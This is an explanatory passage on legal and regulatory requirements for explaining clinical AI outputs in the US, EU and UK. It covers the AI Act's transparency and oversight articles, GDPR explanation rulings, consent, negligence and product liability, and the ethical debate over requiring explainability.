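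A "major component" could be an entire neural network, so this description need not reveal that the network relies on chest drains. The test results might reveal it, because the rule calls for them to be broken down by relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment. If the developer of a pneumothorax classifier had compared results for patients with and without drains, users could have seen a gap like the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found. The developer could have made this comparison without inspecting the network, but only after identifying drains as a possible confounder.

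Another federal rule, which took effect in 2024, applies to certified electronic health record systems. From January 2025, it required developers to give users details of the predictive tools they supply with these systems, including the input features, the training data, any external validation and the steps taken to make the tool fair. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, but they remain in force until a final rule repeals them. They cover a tool's inputs and performance but not the features it has learned.

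### Checking decisions instead of explanations

Regulators can also supervise an AI system by checking its decisions, without asking for an explanation. A regulator could, for example, let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, and relax the review in three stages:

1. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
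3. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.6%. This is useful evidence about common errors, but a serious error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would have about a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

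The calculation assumes that the physician notices every mistake, which is optimistic given the evidence on automation bias. The physician also checks the prescription, which may look sensible even if the treatment later fails. The regulator could limit harm by allowing only a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The same review schedule would be much less reassuring for drugs that can cause rare but fatal reactions.

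The federal exclusion for decision support does not seem to cover such a system, because its third criterion requires the software to make recommendations to a health professional. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

### European device law and Article 13

The European Union regulates medical devices through the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and laboratory tests on samples such as blood through a companion regulation, the IVDR. Under the MDR, manufacturers must evaluate their products clinically, control the risks, and tell users about each product's purpose, performance and remaining risks. An independent assessor called a notified body checks all but the lowest-risk products. These rules require evidence that clinical AI works, but they do not expressly require anyone to explain how a network reached a prediction.

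The AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical AI product is normally high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment of it. Articles 13 and 14, the most relevant to explanation, place duties on the provider (usually the manufacturer) for the benefit of the deployer (in medicine, usually a hospital or clinic).

Article 13 requires the system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions have to cover, among other things:

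- the intended purpose and level of accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks
- where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output
- when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people
- when appropriate, the input data and relevant facts about the training, validation and test data
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output

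The word "interpret" could mean at least two things. Suppose a hospital buys a pneumothorax classifier that gives a patient a score of 0.7. On a narrow reading, staff need to know whether 0.7 is a probability, what threshold to use and how often the software is wrong. On a broader reading, they also need to know why this patient received 0.7.

The list fits the narrow reading better, because it says the provider should describe the system's ability to explain an output "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems will lack that ability. But a provider could not safely ignore explanation, because "sufficiently transparent" may require more of a system whose output is hard to use without reasons. The technical standards that could settle some of this are late.

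The Act also requires technical documentation for assessors and authorities. It must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters". A chest X-ray network can have millions of parameters in the usual machine-learning sense, and describing the relevance of each would be pointless. The phrase may instead refer to input variables or design settings. Even the literal reading wouldn't require translating the network's features into medical concepts.

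### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and detect faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
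- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The third item does not require the provider to build an interpretation tool, since it refers only to available tools. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

The right to override a prediction is also of little use to a clinician who cannot tell when the prediction is wrong. For the pneumothorax classifier, a manufacturer could add a heat map and an override button, but a warning that the software often misses untreated patients would probably help more. Article 14 allows either approach, provided the measures suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A manufacturer ought therefore to have evidence that its measures work for the clinicians who will use them.

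Both articles serve hospitals and their staff. Patients who want an explanation have to rely on other provisions, including Article 86 and data protection law.

### The delay to August 2028

Manufacturers do not yet have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act for medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national assessment systems were behind schedule. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that the start date for AI in devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers most of the high-risk duties but not the Act's separate transparency rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

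The amendment also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, limit duties that overlap with device law, but only where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission could plausibly treat some duties on instructions or risk management as duplicates. This would be harder to argue for the duty to make outputs interpretable, because device law has no express counterpart.

Another change narrows the definition of "safety component", one of the categories that can make AI inside a product high-risk. The term no longer covers functions that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience. This could affect AI that speeds up a scanner, but it matters less for software that diagnoses disease from the scan, because that software is usually a medical device itself.

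Notified bodies that already assess devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act to continue.

### A reform that could remove the duties

A separate reform of device law could make the new date irrelevant. The Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* on medical devices and laboratory tests, published on 16 December 2025, would, among other changes, move both device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. High-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but they apply to products under the laws in Section B only if other legislation imposes them.

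Under the proposal, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to medical devices unless the Commission adopted further legislation, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. No draft of that legislation existed when the firm wrote. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* notes that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it made new rules for devices. But the Commission would not have to reproduce Article 13 in those rules, and the duty would have no effect if it made none.

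Device law would still apply, so manufacturers would need clinical evidence, risk controls and instructions for use. But they would no longer be expressly required to make outputs interpretable or to design for human oversight. The German Medical Association (2026) asked legislators either to drop the move or to write both requirements, along with the AI Act's duties for deployers, into the MDR.

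In May 2026, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to leave the move out of the AI Act amendment. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concluded that the AI Act would therefore continue to apply in full to devices. That conclusion now looks premature. In its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the industry association MedTech Europe called the device reform the "critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns.

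Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from the professional society RAPS. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned about exemptions from the AI Act. The Council adopted its position on 8 December, and the association again objected to weaker safety requirements for AI in medical devices. Testing companies have a commercial interest in more independent testing, and manufacturers have the opposite interest. Still, the warnings suggest that both the committee's and the Council's versions would reduce the AI Act's role in device regulation.

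Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. If they drop the proposed move, Articles 13 and 14 will apply to devices from August 2028. If they accept it unchanged, the articles will apply only to the extent that the Commission later decides.

The reform could also shrink the high-risk category indirectly. The AI Act generally treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product requires an independent assessment, and TÜV-Verband warned of fewer such assessments. Software that moved to a class without independent assessment would fall outside Articles 13 and 14 even if device law stayed in Section A.

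### The UK's AI Airlock workshop

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses its AI Airlock programme to explore regulatory problems with real products. On 18 March 2025, it held an online workshop on what different people need explained. Participants came from the agency, the National Health Service, industry, universities and NICE, the body that writes national clinical guidelines. The agency published the results in October 2025 as *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*.

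Much of the discussion concerned OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. Its first model extracts facts from patient records, and its second matches them to possible treatments. The system combines language models with fixed rules and draws on guidelines, clinical trials and lists of approved drugs. Participants split into groups to discuss three ways of explaining it:

- An explainability statement describes in plain language how the whole system works.
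- "Model reasoning" shows the steps from a patient's information to a recommendation, like a flowchart.
- Quantitative methods such as SHAP score the influence of each input. For OncoFlow, a chart showed which words in a clinical report most affected the information that the system extracted.

Participants agreed that statements need versions for different audiences and suggested a standard template, perhaps endorsed by the MHRA. They wanted short summaries, with further detail that clinicians could open when needed. They also wanted the displayed reasoning to show where data are missing, because patient records often omit preferences and social circumstances that a cancer team would normally discuss.

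The second request would help clinicians catch some errors. If OncoFlow extracted the wrong tumour stage, the later steps could follow the guidelines and still lead to the wrong treatment. A clinician who saw the extracted stage could check it against the record without knowing anything about the language model's features. But a flowchart cannot show why the model misread the stage, and it may leave out influences that aren't steps in the process.

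Participants were more doubtful about quantitative methods. They worried that the scores might not match clinical reasoning and that SHAP itself needs explaining. Some suggested comparing several methods or checking whether the explanations seem plausible to clinicians. Neither check shows that an explanation is faithful to the model, because several methods can share a fault and a plausible explanation can still be false.

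The workshop was a structured discussion, so it did not measure whether any of the three approaches helped clinicians reject bad advice, although participants recommended testing explanations with the people who will use them. The MHRA's report is also inconsistent about accuracy. It lists the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate as a myth, but its summary describes an "ongoing tension between performance and explainability".

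The report states that it is not formal policy, so it places no new duties on manufacturers, but it points them to BS/AAMI 34971:2023, an existing standard on managing the risks of machine learning. Under the standard, an explainable system presents the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, if possible with a weight for each input, such as blood pressure or cholesterol. Manufacturers who cannot fully explain an opaque system should justify this and reduce the resulting risks in other ways.

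## What patients and courts can demand

Patients get little direct help from the rules for device manufacturers. Suppose a woman in an EU country has a narrowed heart valve. Software at her public hospital estimates her chance of dying within 30 days of valve surgery at 22%. The hospital avoids operating on anyone above 15%, so her surgeon refuses to operate and keeps her on medication. She wants to know why the software gave her 22%. Later, when her heart gets worse, she also wants compensation.

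| Law | Who has to answer | What she could get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Whoever controls the data | Her data, and possibly an explanation of the score | The surgeon made the final decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital | The software's role and the main elements of the decision | It covers only some uses of AI |
| Consent law | Surgeon or hospital | Information about risks and alternatives, or damages | Courts have barely considered AI |
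| Negligence | Surgeon or hospital | Damages | Proving that the refusal caused the harm |
| Product liability | Manufacturer | Damages and access to evidence | The new rules cover only newer products |

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether such a decision has been made, and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

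The patient's surgeon made the final decision, so these rights might not seem to apply. Ankolekar, in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, thinks this is true of most clinical AI and points out that human oversight, which is supposed to protect patients, may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

A ruling about a refused loan makes the surgeon's role less decisive. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision, because a bank would "draw strongly" on it and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

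The Court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it generally would not know how the agency had calculated it. Patients could face a similar gap if a hospital sent their data to an outside company and received only a number in return.

The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the patient would need evidence about how surgeons use their software's scores. If they refused 97 of every 100 patients whose scores were above the hospital's limit, she could argue that the software was making the decisions. The hospital could reply that its surgeons would have refused most of those patients anyway. A comparison with surgeons who had not seen the scores would help settle this. If those surgeons refused 95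 of the same 100 patients, the software probably changed little, but if they refused only 60, it probably had a strong influence.

A surgeon also examines the patient and can order more tests, which makes the decision less like a bank's response to a credit score. But a surgeon's signature does not prove that the surgeon judged the case independently. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions greatly reduced the accuracy of even the most experienced radiologists. The Court does not appear to have ruled on a clinical risk score, so it is unclear how much independent judgement would be enough.

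If the score did count as the decision, the hospital might have to stop using it this way, not just explain it. The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. Automated decisions based on health data also generally require the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital therefore has a strong reason to insist that its surgeons decide for themselves.

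If the score did not count as the decision, the patient could still ask for her personal data, probably including the score. She might find a mistake, such as a kidney test that belonged to someone else. She could also argue that she is owed an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions, which may leave room for other cases, but the Court's rulings on that provision so far concern automated decisions.

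### What a meaningful explanation contains

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation or only to general information. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a mobile contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently reached the opposite conclusion.

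The Court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The explanation also had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

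The words "actually applied" matter for clinical AI because they seem to rule out explanations that are plausible but not faithful. If the valve software relied heavily on the patient's postcode, the hospital could not meet this standard by giving her a convincing explanation that mentioned only her heart. However, the court did not say how to test an explanation for faithfulness, or how close an approximation such as a SHAP score has to be.

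*The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) uses an older distinction between three causes of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, the system may make sense only to specialists, or it may be too complex for anyone to understand. The Court's ruling deals fairly well with the first two. For the third, it imposes a duty to explain without showing how a developer could fulfil it.

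The Court did suggest one practical method, which is to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the hospital might tell the patient that normal kidney function would have lowered her score from 22% to 14%, just below the hospital's limit. Staff could check this by rerunning the software with a normal kidney result, without having to name any feature inside the network.

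Such an explanation is useful if the kidney result is out of date, because the patient can ask for a new test. An explanation can also describe the software accurately but be medically misleading, as one citing asthma would have been for the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues studied.

In the Austrian case, an expert consulted by the national court said the agency should give the customer the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after her assessment, so that she could check the explanation against them. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a general standard, although other people's scores would test an explanation's faithfulness much better than a written account alone.

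### Trade secrets

The manufacturer of the valve software might object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the Austrian ruling, whoever controls the data must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the patient may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

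The patient may therefore get only part of the information, but a judge or regulator can examine the rest. Such a review would be especially useful for a list of other patients' scores, which she could not simply receive because it contains their health data. The hospital also needs access to the information. If it controls the data but cannot inspect the software it runs, its contract should require the manufacturer to help with explanations.

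### The gap in Article 86

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets a person ask the deployer, here the hospital, for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

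The AI Act's right to explanation can cover software that only advises a human, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argues that the right could therefore fill a considerable gap in the GDPR. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

But Article 86 applies only if the software is "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Most medical AI is high-risk only as a product regulated under device law. According to a lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), this category covers roughly class IIa devices and above. A network that detects pneumothorax on X-rays is therefore probably high-risk, but a patient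 whose pneumothorax it missed would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Ankolekar overlooks this limit when describing the AI Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI recommendations.

Annex III includes some health uses. The table gives examples from the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

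| Area | Within Annex III | Outside Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Public healthcare | Checks whether someone is eligible for a screening test | Identifies people who need preventive care, without affecting who gets it |
| Health insurance | Assesses an applicant's risk or sets a premium | Checks whether a claim is valid or how much to pay |
| Emergency care | Prioritises patients in an emergency department | Transcribes emergency calls |

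Oddly, Article 86 could help someone who was charged a high premium because of an AI risk assessment, but not someone whose private insurer used AI to refuse to pay for an operation.

The patient with the narrowed valve could argue that the system falls under the entry on public healthcare. The Commission describes an eligibility check as an evaluation of whether a person can receive a service, generally based on criteria set in advance. The hospital's 15% limit looks like such a criterion, and the surgeon's involvement alone would not change the system's classification. The hospital could answer that it made a medical judgement about the danger of surgery, not an administrative decision about her entitlement to care.

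Her bigger difficulty is that the classification depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. If the manufacturer sold the software only to inform surgeons about risk, the hospital's cut-off might not bring it within Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that an organisation that changes a tool's purpose may take on the developer's duties, so the cut-off could still have legal consequences.

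The law firm also points to a less obvious entry, on categorizing people by biometric data. The Commission's draft includes a system that infers the stage of a patient's disease from how they walk, and it counts ECG signals as biometric data. Some diagnostic software might therefore fall under Annex III after all. The valve software would be a doubtful case if it used an ECG along with age and blood results.

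Even if Article 86 applied, the hospital's explanation might not answer her question. The hospital could explain that the software estimated the risk of surgery, that the estimate exceeded the limit, and that the surgeon found no reason for an exception. This would describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why her estimate was 22%. The GDPR right is harder to trigger, but it would entitle her to more information about how the system used her data.

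She may also have to wait, because the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to Latvia's central bank. She might argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, but it would be risky to rely on that argument before the classification rules take effect.

### Emergency triage software

Software that decides how urgently patients need care can appear in Annex III and also be a medical device. The European Commission's draft is unclear about whether one or both routes to high-risk classification then apply. One paragraph states that triage software which qualifies as a device "shall also be classified" as high-risk under the product route if it meets the conditions. The word "also" suggests that both routes apply. But the same paragraph then applies the Annex III route if the product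 route is not applicable, and a later paragraph applies it to triage systems that are not medical devices. This suggests that each system follows only one route.

Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes at once, which would bring the software under Article 86. On the other reading, a patient could get an explanation if a simple tool sorted the queue without any clinical assessment, but perhaps not if a more sophisticated tool that is a medical device assessed their symptoms.

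The wording of Article 86 supports the patient's right to an explanation. It refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list includes emergency triage whether or not the software is also a medical device. This seems the better interpretation, since being a medical device doesn't reduce a patient's need for an explanation. The Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence in the final guidelines.

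### What doctors must disclose about AI

Under consent law, a patient could receive information before treatment without formally requesting it. The law varies between countries, even within the EU, but the British cases are a useful guide to how a court might approach AI.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

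No British court appears to have decided whether a doctor must disclose the use of AI. Under *Montgomery*, a patient would have a good argument for disclosure if the software had never been tested on people like her, or if the doctor had changed his or her mind because of its score. A description of the network's learned features would rarely be material, because it would not help her choose between treatments.

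The patient in the example has a further problem, because the surgeon did not recommend the operation, which in law was an alternative to the medication. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors need to discuss only the alternatives they consider reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support that view. If such a body would agree that surgery was too dangerous, the surgeon would not have to discuss it. But if the surgeon thought surgery unreasonable only because of the software, the experts would have to consider whether relying on it was sound.

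Some US states have disclosure rules. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. This exception resembles the limit in Article 22 of the GDPR, because in both, human involvement reduces what the patient is entitled to know.

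### Negligence when nobody can explain the score

A patient who sues for negligence must normally prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused her harm. In English law, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) protects doctors who follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) adds that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

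Neither case requires a doctor to explain how a tool works internally, so the surgeon would not be negligent just because nobody could say why the network produced 22%. But the surgeon would need a good reason for relying on the score. A sound defence might be that the software had performed well on similar patients, its inputs were correct, and the surgeon's own examination supported the same conclusion. A surgeon who could say only that the software had advised against surgery would have a much weaker defence, because even a sympathetic expert would have little reasoning to support.

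Notes made at the time would therefore help more than a heat map produced for the trial. This also applies when a doctor overrules the software. If the surgeon had refused to operate despite a low score, the court would want to know why.

Opacity can also protect the defendant, because the patient normally has to prove her case. If an expert cannot establish whether the software used a shortcut, the patient needs other evidence, such as poor results in similar patients, to show that relying on the score was unreasonable.

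She also has to prove causation. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years fell from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Even if the valve patient proved that the 22% was a mistake, she would face the same problem if surgery would have given her only a 40% chance of avoiding the harm, though she could succeed if that chance were 60%.

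Other countries divide the burden of proof differently. In Germany, for example, a court presumes that a grossly negligent medical error caused the harm if it could have done so. The European Commission proposed EU-wide rules in 2022 to help claimants prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

There seems to be no leading judgment on whether a clinician is negligent if they cannot explain an AI recommendation. In the US case *Estate of Lokken v UnitedHealth Group*, patients' families alleged that an insurer had used an algorithm to cut off care after hospital stays. In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota let their breach of contract claims continue, partly because the insurer's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. The families did not need to explain how the algorithm worked for these claims to continue, and the court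 did not decide whether the algorithm was wrong.

### Product liability and access to evidence

The patient could instead sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product, without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's revised 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the previous rules would generally still cover older versions of the valve software.

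Under the new directive, the patient still has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered a type of damage the law covers, such as an injury, and that the defect caused it. But several provisions make this easier:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
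- The court can require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily understandable way.
- If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the software was defective.
- It must also presume a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If she proves the defect and her injury is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury.

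If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively hard after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume whichever she could not otherwise prove, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

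This partly reverses the effect that opacity has in a negligence case. If nobody can explain the 22%, the patient can rely on other evidence that the software was probably defective, such as scores that were consistently too high for women. Validation results and the ability to rerun the software would be more useful for this than a saliency map or a written reason. A manufacturer that has kept neither could find it hard to rebut the presumption.

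An earlier Court of Justice ruling, *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (2015), may also help her. It held that a court could treat every pacemaker or implanted defibrillator in a group with a potential defect as defective, without proof that the individual device had failed. Copies of the same software version are even more alike than pacemakers from one production series, so a patient could argue that a serious fault found at one hospital affects the copy at another. She would still have to show that the fault mattered in her case, because software that overestimates the risk for most women might have been right about her.

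The AI Act's duties on interpretability and human oversight could also matter here, if they still apply to medical devices in August 2028. A patient could argue that a manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule by supplying a score that surgeons could not interpret, and ask the court to presume a defect. The manufacturer would probably reply that the surgeon understood the score.

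## Whether explanation should be a condition of clinical use

Legislators could go beyond existing law and bar clinicians from using any AI system whose individual outputs nobody can explain. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. It traces much of the disagreement to the philosophers Alex John London, who puts accuracy ahead of explanation, and Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics.

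### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London's argument, published in 2019, has three main premises:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that have proved effective even when nobody knows how they work. Lithium, a drug for mood disorders, is an example.
2. Explanations in medicine are often less reliable than test results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and clinical trials later showed that this was wrong.
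3. Less accurate tests lead to avoidable illness and death.

He concludes that careful testing of accuracy and reliability should decide which AI systems doctors use.

Critics reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows what her decision is based on, even if she doesn't know how the drug works, so she might reconsider if her patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare her patient with the people in an AI system's training data. But she can compare only the characteristics the developer recorded. The documentation for a pneumothorax classifier could list every patient's age and still omit which patients had chest drains.

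Drug trials usually measure whether patients get better, while many AI studies measure only whether the software's answer matches a label. London's comparison of AI to drugs therefore gives good support to a system that has improved patients' health in trials, but much weaker support to one that only has a high AUC.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that explanation methods can justify trust at all. Suppose a hospital is unsure about a skin cancer classifier and buys a second program to explain it. The second program produces a convincing heat map, but the hospital understands this program no better than it understood the classifier. A third program to explain the second would have the same problem. Durán and Jongsma conclude that trust should rest on evidence that the classifier reliably gives correct results, which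 people can gather without looking inside it.

This objection to explanation is weaker than it seems, because a hospital can also test an explanation method from the outside, for example with a deletion test. If reliability is enough reason to trust an opaque classifier, it should also be enough reason to trust an opaque explanation method that passes such tests. Many current methods do badly on these tests, but that is a fault of those particular methods. The objection also doesn't apply to models that people can read directly, such as the additive model for pneumonia.

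Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability justifies believing a result but not necessarily acting on it. A model might reliably predict which cancer drug gives a patient the best chance of surviving, but the patient might prefer a drug with fewer side effects, so the doctor and patient still have to discuss what to do. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, the first being that a justified belief doesn't necessarily justify acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma wrote that their critics' most prominent concern was whether reliability is a good alternative to transparency.

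### Explanations that create false confidence

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. Oakden-Rayner had earlier led the chest drain audit, which found a serious fault without explaining any individual prediction.

Post hoc explanations can also make clinicians think they understand a system when they don't. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct major errors when they use models that emphasise explainability, possibly because they have too much information to take in. If clinicians do miss more errors with these models, a legal requirement for explainability could make patients less safe.

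These are good reasons not to require a heat map or a list of SHAP scores, but they don't rule out requiring better explanations. An explanation can simplify without being false. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review compares explanation methods to the ideal gas law, which ignores many details about real gases but still helps people understand them. A strict requirement could also encourage developers to use readable models, which Rudin argues aren't necessarily less accurate.

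*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* makes a practical case for such models. Clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and an accurate system does little good if they ignore it. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time by themselves. If they follow a black box with 90% accuracy in half of their cases, they will be right 80% of the time. If they follow a readable model with 85% accuracy in nine cases out of ten, they will be right 83.5% of the time. (This assumes that they are no better at choosing which advice to follow.)

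But a false explanation could increase use just as much if it were persuasive. The argument supports getting clinicians to use good systems, and clear evidence of accuracy might do that too.

### Consent, responsibility and finding errors

Amann and colleagues (2020) argue for explainability from legal, medical and patient perspectives in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They think patients cannot give informed consent unless someone explains how the AI reached its recommendation. They worry that doctors will follow an opaque system to avoid blame. They also expect explanations to help settle disagreements between doctors and software, whichever is wrong.

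On consent, Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients already agree to treatment for illnesses that have no known cause or were diagnosed by ruling out everything else. They cite an estimate that as many as two in three patients have at least one symptom for which doctors give no biological cause. But the doctor can tell these patients that the cause is unknown and which tests ruled out other diseases. With AI, the equivalent would be telling the patient how often the software is wrong and that nobody knows why it gave this result. Consent therefore seems to require honesty about what is unknown more than an explanation of the output.

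Blackman and Veerapen also argue that software doesn't need to explain its treatment recommendations. A doctor who has other grounds for choosing the treatment can explain those to the patient, they say, and a doctor who has none couldn't judge the software's explanation anyway. The second claim is too strong, because a doctor who doesn't know which treatment is best could still notice from the explanation that the software had used another patient's kidney test.

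The argument about disagreement is harder to dismiss. One author in the review thinks that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a black box has no rational way to resolve the conflict. This is an exaggeration. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases:

software right, doctor wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

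doctor right, software wrong: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The software is right in 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of the disagreements, so the doctor has a reason to lean towards it even without an explanation. But she is right in the other 31%, and she can't tell from the accuracy figures which cases those are. A faithful explanation might help her identify them, for instance by showing that the software relied on an old ECG. Another test might also show who is right, if there is time for one.

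### Changes that validation cannot foresee

Supporters of requiring explanations also point out that software can fail when conditions change. One model outperformed expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development, but it could not grade many of the images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. An explanation would have helped little, because staff could see that the software was failing.

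Abgrall and colleagues describe a change that would be harder to notice. Deasy and colleagues built a model to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using many variables from patient records. A visit from a priest was one of the strong predictors of imminent death. This predictor works as long as priests mostly visit dying patients. If the hospital began offering a visit to everyone on admission, the model could overestimate the risk for recovering patients. Validation on older records would not reveal the problem, but anyone who saw the list of important variables could have predicted it.

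Blackman and Veerapen reply that an explainable model can also fail in a new setting, and that a wrong answer can come with a reasonable-looking explanation. They would rather have developers disclose how they trained and tested the model. The hospital could also monitor the model's accuracy, but some patients would receive wrong predictions before anyone noticed.

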